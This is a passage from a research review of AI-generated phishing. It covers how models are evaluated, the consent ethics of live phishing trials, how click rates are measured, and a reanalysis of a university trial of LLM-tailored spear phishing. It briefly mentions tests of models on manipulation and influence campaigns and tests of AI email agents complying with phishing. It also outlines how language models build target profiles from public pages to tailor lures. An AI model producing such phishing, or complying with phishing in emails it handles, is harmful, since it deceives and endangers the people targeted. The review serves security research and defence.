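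Four people also rated ten conversations per model from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Meta's Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.89, which supports using the judge in place of human raters, at least to separate weak models from strong ones. It doesn't show that the judge or the human raters can predict how real victims would respond, and Wan and colleagues warn that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

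Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how often phishing attempts succeeded, again according to a judge. Llama 3 70B succeeded in 24% of attempts and the larger 405B model in 14%. But Llama 3 70B was both the victim and the judge. The smaller model may have been better at manipulation, or its messages may have worked better because the victim and judge were the same model. These success rates are not comparable to click rates because no person received a message.

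More recent system cards include broader tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a category for harmful manipulation, which could cover much more than phishing. According to a summary titled *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model on influence campaigns by counting how many of 70 success criteria it met. The version with full safety training refused and scored near zero. A low score can reflect refusal rather than inability, which is why Meta used versions of Llama 3 without safety training.

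Some AI systems now manage people's email, so developers also have reason to test them as recipients of phishing. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) used an LLM judge only to screen out unrealistic emails, then recorded whether AI agents complied, which is different from whether a person clicks. For human targets, the equivalent test is to send the scored emails to real people. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that this would be the strongest test of their emails but ruled it out on ethical grounds.

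## How can researchers send phishing to people who have not agreed to it?

Most live phishing studies get less than full consent, either from an employer on behalf of its staff or from volunteers who agree to a study whose description leaves out the phishing. Ethics boards accept both under certain conditions, although some large trials never went before a board.

### Why full consent spoils the measurement

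Informed consent normally requires researchers to disclose what a study involves, make sure participants understand it, and let them refuse or leave. In a phishing study, full disclosure would mean telling people that researchers will send them fake emails and count their clicks. Those who agreed would probably read their email more warily than usual. The click rate would also exclude people who refused, who may differ from those who took part.

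*Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, 2006) describes ethics and accuracy as conflicting aims. It defines an ethical experiment as one that exposes participants to no risk and lets them or their representatives verify this. An accurate experiment measures the success rate of a real attack, rather than just an upper or lower bound on it. The aims conflict because any safeguard that targets can see gives them a clue that real phishing would not.

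Some researchers therefore do not measure real clicks. Francia and colleagues would have had to send highly personal deceptive messages into real workplaces to test the effect of mentioning coworkers' names and shared projects in the field. They chose their openly disclosed survey instead. Participants could withdraw without penalty, and there was no deception to reveal afterwards. *Abusing Phone Numbers and Cross-Application Features for Crafting Targeted Attacks* (2015) had people role-play receiving phishing in messaging apps, because a live test would have meant obtaining their phone numbers by deception.

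In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), Resnik and Finn argue that researchers can run live experiments without informed consent if they keep risks low, protect privacy, let people opt out before the experiment starts and debrief them when it ends. The early opt-out is the hardest condition to meet because people have to know about the experiment to opt out of it.

Researchers can ask people to agree in advance to studies that might deceive them, without saying how. For *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), researchers recruited only survey panel members who had agreed to this, and sent deceptive login alerts to their personal email accounts. An employer could keep a similar list, although people willing to join it may react to phishing differently from their colleagues.

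### The conditions for waiving consent

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves a university's research on people, can waive consent under a federal regulation known as the Common Rule. Cal State San Marcos' *Waiver Regulations* lists four conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
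- The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
- Participants receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life. The University of Nebraska Medical Center interprets this as the daily life of an average person (*Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*). Ordinary people receive phishing emails all the time, and a simulated one whose link leads to a harmless page is safer than a real one.

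The comparison is less favourable for tailored phishing at work. Czybik and colleagues cite a security company's figure that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails, so an email built from a file about its recipient is rare. Employers also don't learn who clicked on ordinary phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study inside a company, lists interrupted work, discomfort and embarrassment as the main risks. Employees who failed a test faced no consequences, except that one group had to take training after two failures.

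The condition on rights and welfare is vaguer. Emory University's *Waiver of Consent* suggests that boards consider whether participants would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. To find out without warning their targets, researchers could describe the planned study to similar people at another organisation and ask whether they would object.

Phishing studies meet the condition on practicability more easily. According to guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, this condition concerns whether the research is practicable, not whether the researchers could reach people to ask them. A study can qualify if asking for consent would threaten the validity of its results, but this only justifies hiding facts that would change people's behaviour. In its deception experiment, *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* told participants about the study but withheld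 its purpose and the details of the second email, which was the phishing email. If a study can answer its research question with volunteers recruited this way, the case for skipping consent altogether is weak.

The current version of the Common Rule adds the condition that a study using identifiable private information must be impracticable without it. Spear phishing needs names and addresses. However, the rule counts information as private only if people can reasonably expect it not to become public, so a profile drawn from staff web pages may not be subject to this condition.

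Many computer scientists also follow the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Respect for persons counts against any deception. Justice concerns who bears the burden, and a workplace trial has an advantage here because the people who receive the fake emails also receive the training. Respect for law matters because a phishing study imitates a crime, often in the name of a real organisation.

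Czybik and colleagues appeal to beneficence, arguing that their study added little risk because the university would have sent its staff generic phishing anyway, and because they read every tailored email before it went out. The first reason is a good defence of the generic emails, but it doesn't cover the tailored ones, since the usual training would not have included emails based on web searches about each recipient. Reading the emails guards against offensive text but doesn't address objections to profiling the recipients.

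The same principles protect people outside the study. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) says that no amount of deception is justified if it would significantly harm bystanders. In a phishing study, bystanders could include a colleague whose name appears as the sender or the staff of a company that the email imitates. Help desks are affected too. For *Users really do respond to smishing* (2022), a study of phishing by text message, the researchers expected that some participants might contact the university's IT department even though a debriefing message would follow.

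### How live trials reached their targets

The trials differ mainly in whether the targets were employees or volunteers. Czybik and colleagues ran their trial within the phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) covered 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) covered 182 adult volunteers in Florida, aged 18 to 90, who each received 60 simulated phishing emails over 30 days. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers, mainly around universities.

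| Study | What targets knew beforehand | Who reviewed the plan | Chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | A phishing exercise was coming | University administration, personnel council, data protection officers | None |
| Rozema and Davis | Simulations were a condition of employment | The company and an IRB | None |
| *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | The company might send simulations | An IRB, with the company's security and data protection officers | For 60 days after debriefing |
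| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | The study was about how well they "understand themselves and others" | An IRB | Before joining and again after debriefing |
| Heiding and colleagues | They would receive "targeted marketing emails" | An IRB | Before joining |

The volunteers in the study by Heiding and colleagues gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, in return for a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The researchers told them they would receive emails based on this information, but did not mention phishing, false sender addresses or that clicks would be recorded. The volunteers had therefore agreed to receive personalised emails from the researchers, but not to be tested on whether they would fall for phishing.

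The Florida participants gave written consent to a larger project that included home sessions, lab visits, genetic testing and questionnaires sent to their personal email. Alongside these, they received two fake emails a day. They had agreed to much more than the volunteers in the study by Heiding and colleagues, but knew less about the emails, because nobody had told them to expect any apart from the questionnaires.

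Neither the Braunschweig university nor the researchers' own institute has an IRB, a situation Czybik and colleagues describe as common in Europe. Other bodies did part of an IRB's job. The data protection officers of both institutions approved the handling of personal data, and the personnel council, which employees elect to look after working conditions, approved the training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study at a European holding company, the company's data protection officer carried out the internal review.

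A data protection officer mainly checks whether an organisation may lawfully collect and store information, while an IRB must also ask whether the research justifies misleading people. Researchers without a board can apply its standards themselves, but then they decide whether their own experiment is acceptable. Those in the login study did this by following the Menlo Report and developing their plan with experienced colleagues.

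### Can an employer consent for its staff?

The case for letting employers decide is that a click at work also endangers other people, since an attacker who gets into one account may reach colleagues' files or customers' money. Employers therefore have a legitimate interest in testing everyone, and the employees who most need practice might be the first to opt out. The Braunschweig university forbids opt-outs from its training for security reasons.

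Permission to train staff does not include permission to experiment on them. New employees who are told that simulations are mandatory cannot opt out without finding another job. Rozema and Davis's study also did more than observe an ordinary training programme. It randomly assigned employees to lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training until after the test, and it used emails at three levels of difficulty.

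The IRB nevertheless concluded that the study was not human subjects research from the university's point of view, because the academic side analysed de-identified data from the company's routine operations. That ruling concerned the data the researchers received, so it doesn't settle whether employees should have had a say in an experiment that partly determined what training and emails they received. The company study in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* went through a fuller process. An IRB approved it and waived consent, and afterwards the researchers debriefed the employees and let them opt out.

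Approval by an elected staff council falls between individual consent and no consent. An employee may still object to what the council accepts, but the council can win protections that one employee probably couldn't. In Braunschweig, the council insisted that clicks remain anonymous so that nobody could face retaliation for falling for an email. The council and the administration also required advance notice, even though the researchers expected this to lower the click rate.

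Because the clicks were anonymous, Czybik and colleagues could not delete one person's data on request. They present this as a conflict between two ethical aims and warn that their compromise is not a general template. However, anonymity only explains why people couldn't withdraw afterwards. The researchers could have taken someone off the mailing list before the first email without linking any name to a click, but the university had banned opt-outs.

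### Does debriefing repair the deception?

A debriefing tells people what the researchers did and why, and usually how to spot the trick next time. It can also let them decide whether their data is used. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues let participants withdraw their data after learning the study's real purpose, and all 182 allowed its use. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, participants who opted out after the debriefing still received full payment.

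Heiding and colleagues told their volunteers that clicking a link is a normal thing to do, not a failure. They also explained how public information could expose people to attacks and how to clean up their digital footprint. Nobody complained, and several wrote to say they had enjoyed taking part. This is encouraging, but the volunteers had signed up for research and no employer was involved.

*Social Phishing* (2007), by Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, describes an experiment at Indiana University in which students received emails that seemed to come from their friends. The researchers had approval to phish the students without their consent, and debriefed them afterwards. On a website where participants could discuss the experiment, some called it unethical, illegal or useless, and wanted the university to dismiss or discipline the researchers. No one who commented admitted falling for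 the email.

The university's support centre received 30 complaints about that experiment, equal to about 1.7% of the 1,731 participants. Complaints at this rate are easy to miss in a small study. If each person had a 1.7% chance of complaining, a trial with 101 participants would receive no complaints about one time in six (0.983 to the power of 101 is 0.18). Complaints also undercount distress, since embarrassed people may say nothing.

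Debriefing may even cause some of the distress. *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments* (Finn and Jakobsson, 2007) suggests that it may sometimes be kinder not to tell targets about the experiment. Finn had reviewed phishing experiments for an IRB, and Jakobsson had helped to run them, including the one at Indiana. They argue that people who never learn of the deception have nothing to feel foolish or angry about. CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from an internet research centre, called this an "amazing claim".

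The argument for not telling people about a study afterwards has some force when the email was one of many they ignored. But people who don't know about a study can't complain about it, withdraw from it or learn from it, so silence also protects the researchers. It leaves false beliefs in place too, and someone who took a fake conference invitation seriously might spend an afternoon writing an abstract for it.

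Some trials do not debrief the people they target. In the company study reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), employees knew that the company ran phishing exercises, but they learned that a particular email was fake only if they were in one training group and fell for it. The researchers did not apply to an IRB because their institution did not require approval for the analysis of anonymised data. They acknowledge that such experiments can waste employees' time and make them distrust the company.

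*Abusing Phone Numbers and Cross-Application Features for Crafting Targeted Attacks* argues that a face-to-face debriefing is almost impossible to reproduce online. An email can explain the study, but the researcher can't see who is upset and may not know who has read it. In the login study, the researchers debriefed everyone, including people who had dropped out, and closely monitored a feedback form. They received no complaints.

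### Do profiles built from public data add a privacy harm?

For their trial, Czybik and colleagues collected about 20,000 web pages on 4,010 employees and used language models to condense them into profiles. Anyone with a search engine could have found the same pages, but compiling them into profiles may still have done extra harm. As precautions, the researchers ran the models on their own servers, never linked identities to clicks in the analysis, and committed to deleting the profiles after the study.

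But people put their details online for particular purposes. A lecturer who lists her research interests for students has not agreed to their use in a phishing email, and gathering scattered facts in one place makes them more useful to an attacker. At Indiana, some participants objected that the researchers had violated their privacy by using information the participants had posted themselves. Profiles can also contain mistakes. The models in Braunschweig sometimes merged people with similar names, so a profile might include facts about someone who had never worked at the university.

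Czybik and colleagues seem to have recognised a limit to what they could do without consent. When they compared their profiles with ones made by ChatGPT, which runs on an outside company's servers, they included only people who had consented.

*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) includes a hypothetical case that helps to separate the privacy problem from the deception. A university first sends its staff generic phishing, with advance notice and anonymous results. It then trains a language model on the staff's own emails and sends them personalised phishing. Ruohonen and colleagues judge each phase by duties, consequences and the character of the people involved. They find that the generic phase passes all three tests, but the personalised phase passes only on consequences.

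They mainly object to the use of private emails without permission, not to personalised phishing itself. They believe the university could have solved the problem fairly easily, probably by obtaining informed consent. That seems optimistic, because asking people for permission to use their emails for personalised phishing would warn them about it. Their criticism also doesn't apply directly to Braunschweig, where the material was public.

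Ruohonen and colleagues point out that consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing personal data under European data protection law, and that a research project may be able to rely on the public interest instead. A profile of a target can therefore be lawful even if that person would have refused consent.

Using volunteers does not fully solve the consent problem. Heiding and colleagues told their volunteers that the emails would use information they had provided, but the AI tool also searched social media and personal websites, which that description does not clearly cover. Francia and colleagues' participants typed in the first name of a coworker, who was not in the study and had no chance to refuse. The researchers treated these names as other people's personal data, asked for first names only, and warned participants not to enter anything confidential. The names still went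 to OpenAI, which by default can keep such data for up to 30 days to monitor abuse.

Building profiles of the targets probably adds little harm if researchers delete the profiles and nobody else sees them. It is still a separate intrusion from the email, and it affects even people who never open the message. A board that approves simulated phishing should therefore decide separately whether the researchers may build the profiles.

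### Does publishing the method help attackers?

Researchers who show that AI can write effective phishing also have to decide how much of their method to reveal. Heiding and colleagues withheld their tool and their prompts. Czybik and colleagues published their prompts but withheld the code, which they offer to security institutions and academic collaborators under confidentiality agreements. Francia and colleagues published a prompt with placeholders, but not participant data or emails tied to real workplaces.

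The argument for secrecy is strongest for a finished tool, since anyone with the code for the Braunschweig system could start an attack without understanding how the system works. But secrecy may not delay a capable attacker for long. Czybik and colleagues say that misuse takes notable effort without the code, yet in the same paper they call their workflow straightforward to implement.

Withholding the prompts also makes results harder to check, because other researchers can't tell whether a high click rate reflects the model's ability or unusually good instructions. Researchers can preserve much of the scientific value by publishing the design and results and sharing the full method only with vetted researchers. But the original team usually decides who counts as trustworthy, and it might be slow to help its critics.

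### Simulations that cause distress

Some of the worst reactions have been to ordinary security tests rather than academic research. In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed its employees about a $650 holiday bonus. The bonus did not exist, and about 500 people who responded learned that they had failed a phishing test. GoDaddy apologised after the test became public. In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a simulated phishing email about a case of Ebola on campus. The university apologised and acknowledged that the message had caused unnecessary panic and might undermine trust in public health information.

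In both cases, the harm came from the message's story rather than its link. People who believed the Ebola warning but didn't click still had reason to be frightened, yet the test would count them as having resisted the phishing. A low click rate therefore doesn't show that a simulation was harmless. A debriefing also wouldn't fully repair the harm if people were slower to believe the next real health warning.

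Reviewers can prevent such cases by reading a lure before it goes out, which is easy when everyone gets the same one. AI-written spear phishing takes much more work to review because every target receives a different email. Czybik and colleagues read all of theirs and removed four as inappropriate. Heiding and colleagues needed about a minute to check an email even when they changed nothing. At that pace, one person would need about 55 hours to check the 3,310 tailored emails in the Braunschweig trial, slightly longer than the roughly 50 hours the system took to produce all 4,010 of its emails.

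Francia and colleagues could not check their emails in advance because GPT-4o wrote them while participants were taking the survey. The risk was lower in this study because participants knew the messages were fictional. But the researchers still considered that someone might later misremember one as real, or cause confusion by discussing it with the coworker it named.

Rozema and Davis dealt with the problem by excluding highly distressing stories, such as family emergencies. This is a sensible precaution, but criminals have no reason to leave such stories out, and frightened people may click more readily. If they do, click rates from ethical trials will underestimate how often people click in attacks that exploit fear, however realistic the remaining emails are.

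## What does a click count, and what moves the rate?

Researchers record a click when their web server receives a request through a link made for one recipient. Usually the recipient opened the link, but security software can send the same request. Even when the count is accurate, the click rate can vary widely depending on which emails are included in the denominator. Filters, link formatting and the choice of lure can also change the rate severalfold, whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

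### How software records a click

*What You See is Not What You Get* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical set-up from a phishing exercise at a large organisation. A program called GoPhish gave every email address an anonymous ID and put that ID in the link sent to the address. When someone opened the link, GoPhish recorded the ID, the time, the network address and the type of software. Each email also contained an invisible image with the same ID, and GoPhish counted the email as opened when an email program loaded the image.

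Some email services fetch links and images on their own servers before the recipient sees anything. Zhuo and colleagues therefore removed events from network addresses that belonged to email providers or hosting companies. They also dropped 27 users with more than 20 recorded actions each, and 22 who had apparently clicked from several email programs. These rules can also remove real clicks, such as those from someone whose VPN runs through a hosting company.

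Opens are harder to count than clicks because they are recorded when a tracking image loads, and many email programs block images. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (Gamisch and Pöhn, 2023), 26% of employees clicked in the first exercise but only 6% loaded the tracking image. A person has to open an email to click a link in it, so either most opens went unrecorded or software did some of the clicking. The researchers suspected that the email provider's spam filter was opening links. But 17% of employees also entered data, which a filter is unlikely to do, so most of the clicks were probably real. One employee recognised the email as phishing partly because of the tracking code added to the link for measurement.

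The number of reports recorded depends on how people report. In the same exercise, nine employees asked the internal support team whether the email was genuine. A system that counts only clicks on a "report phishing" button would miss an employee who calls the help desk instead.

Counts of submitted passwords are uncertain as well. For *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (2019), Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues sent phishing emails to employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. To protect the employees, the researchers didn't store their entries, so someone who recognized the phishing and entered an insult as a password would count as a victim. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* had the same problem.

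### One campaign, three click rates

Suppose a university sends a phishing email to 2,000 addresses, of which 400 no longer exist. The other 1,600 emails arrive, the tracking image records 640 opens, and 96 people click. The last column shows the results if a security scanner opens another 32 links and the university mistakes these for human clicks.

| Base | Emails | Click rate | Click rate with scanner |
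|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 2,000 | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Delivered | 1,600 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Recorded as opened | 640 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The click rate per email sent is closest to what an attacker with an old address list would get. The rate per email opened is a better measure of how persuasive the text is, because it excludes people who never opened the email. But if image blocking hides half the opens, this rate comes out twice as high as it should.

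The gap can be even wider in practice. Zhuo and colleagues' exercise went to 12,639 addresses, including some that belonged to former staff. After filtering, the researchers had 2,375 people who opened the email and 285 who clicked. That is 12% of those who opened it but only 2.3% of the addresses. The 2.3% is too low because the researchers discarded clicks without a recorded open and excluded people who read the email in a web browser, but the 12,639 addresses include both groups.

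### Filters and link formatting

Researchers often exempt their lures from the spam filter, which raises the number of clicks per email sent:

clicks per email sent = share delivered × clicks per email delivered

If a filter lets through 5% of phishing emails, as at the university where Bethany and colleagues worked, and 6% of the emails that arrive are clicked, an attacker gets a click rate of 0.3% (0.05 × 0.06), while a trial exempt from the filter gets 6%. The gap may be smaller for carefully written lures, since filters catch crude mass phishing more easily. Bypassing the filter can also distort comparisons between lures. If the filter would have stopped most generic emails but few tailored ones, the trial understates the advantage of tailoring.

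Link formatting also affects the click rate. Zhuo and colleagues randomly assigned employees to receive the same email with a visible web address, a button or linked words. Among those who opened the email, 5.4% clicked when the address was visible and 13.3% when a button or words hid it. Phone users clicked on linked words more often than computer users did (26.9% against 18.5%), but were no more likely to click on a visible address. A trial that compares AI-written and human-written lures therefore has to format their links identically, because the effect of a button could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the writing.

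### Warnings and earlier training

Some live trials require advance notice. The closest evidence on how much this lowers the click rate comes from Baillon and colleagues, although they tested general information about phishing, not notice of a coming exercise. They divided 10,929 ministry employees into four groups, keeping each work unit together so that the groups wouldn't influence one another. One group received three emails with infographics about phishing. Another received a simulated phishing email and, later that day, a message explaining that it was fake. A third received both, and the fourth received neither. All four groups then received the same phishing email about a full mailbox.

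In the group with no preparation, about a third clicked and 22% submitted a password. The infographics reduced clicks by 7 percentage points and password submissions by 6. The earlier phishing email reduced clicks by 9 points and password submissions by 8, and adding infographics to it made little further difference. These effects may be underestimates, because one division posted a notice about the first phishing email where employees in all four groups could see it.

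Notice of a coming exercise could have a larger effect, since people would then expect a fake email soon. The ministry's last infographic arrived 12 days before the final test and contained no hint that a test was coming. The 7-point reduction is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of advance notice in the trial by Czybik and colleagues.

The Dutch experiment also shows why before-and-after comparisons are unreliable. Among employees who received both phishing emails, about 15% clicked on the first and more than 20% on the second. Comparison with a control group showed that the first exercise had made people more careful, but without that group the ministry might have concluded the opposite. The click rate probably rose because the second email was harder to recognise, or because people had more time to click before the researchers revealed that it was fake.

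According to *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, earlier studies from other workplaces give conflicting evidence on whether training lowers click rates, raises them or has no effect. Rozema and Davis found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports, but their control group was small because the company needed most employees to complete their annual training on time.

Ordinary company records can't establish whether training lowers the click rate, because employees often receive training only after they click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails delivered to university employees between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked saw a training page, and these people clicked on the next email 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects existing differences between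 the two groups. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The pages worked better when they appealed to emotion or explicitly urged people to report phishing.

### How much rates vary between hospitals

Hospital data show how much click rates vary even when language models don't write the emails. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* (Gordon, Wright and colleagues, 2019) collected the results of 95 simulated campaigns at six institutions from 2011 to 2018. Employees clicked on 422,062 of 2,971,945 emails, or 14.2%. The median campaign's click rate was higher, at 16.7%, probably because larger campaigns tended to have lower rates.

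| Campaigns | Number | Median click rate | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office lures | 37 | 12.2% | 7.2–20.7% |
| Personal lures | 22 | 15.9% | 6.8–24.5% |
| IT lures | 36 | 18.6% | 13.9–25.6% |
| Institution with the lowest rate | 3 | 7.4% | 5.8–9.6% |
| Institution with the highest rate | 5 | 30.7% | 25.2–34.4% |
| First five at each institution | 28 | 25.1% | 13.8–31.1% |
| After the tenth at each institution | 48 | 13.4% | 6.3–18.8% |

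IT lures, such as warnings about a full mailbox, had a higher raw click rate than office lures, such as notices about safety training, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the institution, its experience with simulations, the year and the season. After adjustment, office lures had slightly higher odds of a click, though this could easily be due to chance. The raw difference may reflect which hospitals sent which lures and when.

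If researchers sent AI-written emails to the institution with the highest rate and human-written ones to the institution with the lowest, AI could appear four times as effective even if the emails were equally good. Random assignment within one organisation avoids this problem, but it remains when a new trial is compared with a published average, especially when the averages differ so much. Keepnet (2026), a company that runs phishing simulations, quotes a median click rate of 1.4% for email simulations from Verizon's latest data breach report. That is less than a tenth of the hospital median, and the Dutch ministry's unprepared employees clicked more than 20 times as often.

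Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) also found that the median click rate was 40% higher in voice and text simulations than in email ones (2% versus 1.4%). The voice and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

### Should companies count something else?

Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* analyses 2.47 million simulated attacks and urges companies to measure leaked credentials and reports of phishing as well as clicks, according to *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, September 2026). Pistachio sells phishing simulations, so it has an interest in how customers judge them.

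Pistachio's announcement, *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, has a headline figure of 2,473,158 simulations sent to 1,288 organisations, but its findings come from only the 648 organisations with a complete 12-month record. These had 123,692 users. The comparison of different stages of training used 354,962 simulations, about a seventh of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026).

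Clicks peaked six months into the programme, when tests were most frequent and about half of them were hard. By 12 months, clicks had fallen by 27%, leaked credentials by 41% and reports by 19%. Users were by then reporting emails nearly twice as often as they clicked, but this ratio had improved only because clicks fell faster than reports. Pistachio emphasises the ratio and interprets it as growing vigilance. The average number of simulations per person had also dropped by 20%, from 3.5 to 2.8. If Pistachio counted people who acted at least once, or total actions per person, fewer tests could explain much of the decline in all three measures. The groups at each stage also contained partly different people.

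The report's highest click rate, 41.31% for construction departments, is the share of users who clicked at least once in a year, so it isn't comparable to the hospitals' rates per email. If every email had an independent 6% chance of a click, a user who received ten in a year would have a 46% chance of clicking at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰).

Still, Pistachio is right that a company can misjudge its security if it looks only at clicks. Employees may learn to recognise a set of test emails without getting better at spotting new ones. Their reports can also come early enough to protect colleagues. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, the company received a report before anyone interacted with the lure in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email template and training group.

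In Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026), John Wilson, a researcher at the security company Fortra, instead calls the click rate the most important metric for training, because a single click can install malware even if the person never enters a password. He also warns that encouraging reports too strongly could overwhelm the security team with false alarms.

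The best measure depends on the question. A company that wants to know how quickly it would detect an attack needs to track reports of the email, and one worried about stolen passwords needs to track submissions. Clicks are usually better than submissions for comparing two lures, because submissions also depend on how convincing the fake login page is. If a trial paired AI-written emails with a better login page, the page could account for some of the submissions attributed to the emails.

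### After a real click

Simulations can't measure stolen money, hijacked accounts or what an attacker does next. They count a click the same way whether the person might realize their mistake an hour later and call the help desk in time to prevent any loss, or might notice nothing while an attacker reads their email and writes to colleagues from their account.

Changing the password may not end a real attack, because an attacker who has stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, may still have access. Attackers increasingly steal these cookies, according to SpyCloud's *Phishing Attacks Surge as Employee Data Is Exposed* (2026), a press release from a company that sells identity protection. In SpyCloud's survey of security professionals at large organisations, 58% said they struggled to work out which credentials or sessions a phishing incident had exposed.

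Losses also depend on what the compromised account can access and on whether the attacker switches to another channel. Rozema and Davis cite a group of attacks in 2022 and 2023 that compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations and cost the casino company MGM Resorts an estimated $100 million. According to Keepnet, the MGM breach began with a ten-minute phone call to the help desk, so even a complete count of email clicks would not have included it.

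Breach records have the opposite limitation, because they cover only attacks that succeeded. Verizon found that phishing was the way in for 16% of the breaches it analysed. The records don't show how many emails the attackers sent or how many people clicked without harm, so nobody can combine them with a simulated click rate to calculate the expected loss from a lure.

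## How often do employees click on AI-written phishing?

In large workplace trials, employees have clicked on between about 3% and 21% of the AI-written phishing emails sent to them. Most of this range comes from differences between workplaces and between the stories told in the emails. Tailoring an email to its recipient probably also increases clicks, though by less than the headline result of the best-known trial suggests. A human who tailored emails by hand did much better than the AI.

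### The Braunschweig trial

Czybik and colleagues ran their trial on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. They gathered the employees' email addresses as an outside attacker would, mainly from public staff pages. Web searches found information linked to 4,010 of the addresses and nothing for the other 3,731.

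Spear phishing emails are tailored to the recipient, so only people with public information could receive them. The researchers randomly divided the 3,731 people without public information between two generic emails. Of the 4,010 with public information, they randomly chose 100 to receive human-written spear phishing and 600 to receive the generic emails, 300 for each. The remaining 3,310 received AI-written spear phishing.

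The four kinds of email differed in more than their author:

- **AI-written spear phishing:** Language models summarised up to five web pages about each person, chose a suitable sender from a fixed list and wrote an individual email. Most were about university matters, such as conference invitations, requests to collaborate and seminars.
- **Human-written spear phishing:** A senior researcher had the same information and the same list of senders, with five minutes to read and two to write.
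- **AI-written generic phishing:** GPT-4o wrote three emails, and the researchers picked an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication.
- **Human-written generic phishing:** The researchers adapted a password notice from the university's earlier training.

The emails went out during working hours over two weeks. Employees had been asked in the briefing a week earlier to delete any suspicious message without clicking, even if they guessed it was part of the exercise.

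| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per email sent | Clicks per email delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Human-written spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| AI-written generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Human-written generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The generic rates were slightly low for this university. In 2024, two similar password notices had drawn clicks from 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff. Czybik and colleagues suggest that employees had become more careful, and that more of them may have been on holiday this time.

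### Did tailoring almost triple the click rate?

The paper's main claim is that AI-written spear phishing almost triples the click rate of generic phishing, from about 4% to 10.0%. However, the 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the generic rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the rate for AI-written spear phishing is 10.4%, so the paper's comparison slightly understates the effect of tailoring.

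A larger problem biases the comparison in the other direction, in favor of tailored emails. Everyone who received a tailored email had public information online, but about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had none, and those people clicked less. An appendix to the paper gives the numbers needed to separate people with public information from those without. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from those numbers.

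| Recipients and email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With public information** | | | | |
| AI-written spear phishing | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Human-written spear phishing | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 16.9–33.5% |
| AI-written generic | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 4.4–10.5% |
| Human-written generic | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 3.0–8.1% |
| **Without public information** | | | | |
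| AI-written generic | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% | 2.4–4.2% |
| Human-written generic | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% | 3.1–5.0% |

Across the two generic emails, 5.9% of recipients with public information clicked, compared with 3.6% of those without, so the headline result partly reflects a difference between the two groups of people. One possible reason for this difference is that an address that appears nowhere on the web is more likely to belong to someone who rarely uses it.

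Among people with public information about them, AI-written spear phishing had 1.5 times the click rate of the AI-written generic email and 2.1 times that of the human-written generic email. Compared with the two generic emails combined, tailoring seems to have raised the click rate by roughly 80%.

These ratios are uncertain because few people in the comparison groups clicked. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error for the two AI-written emails is:

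√(1/330 − 1/3,177 + 1/18 − 1/264) ≈ 0.23

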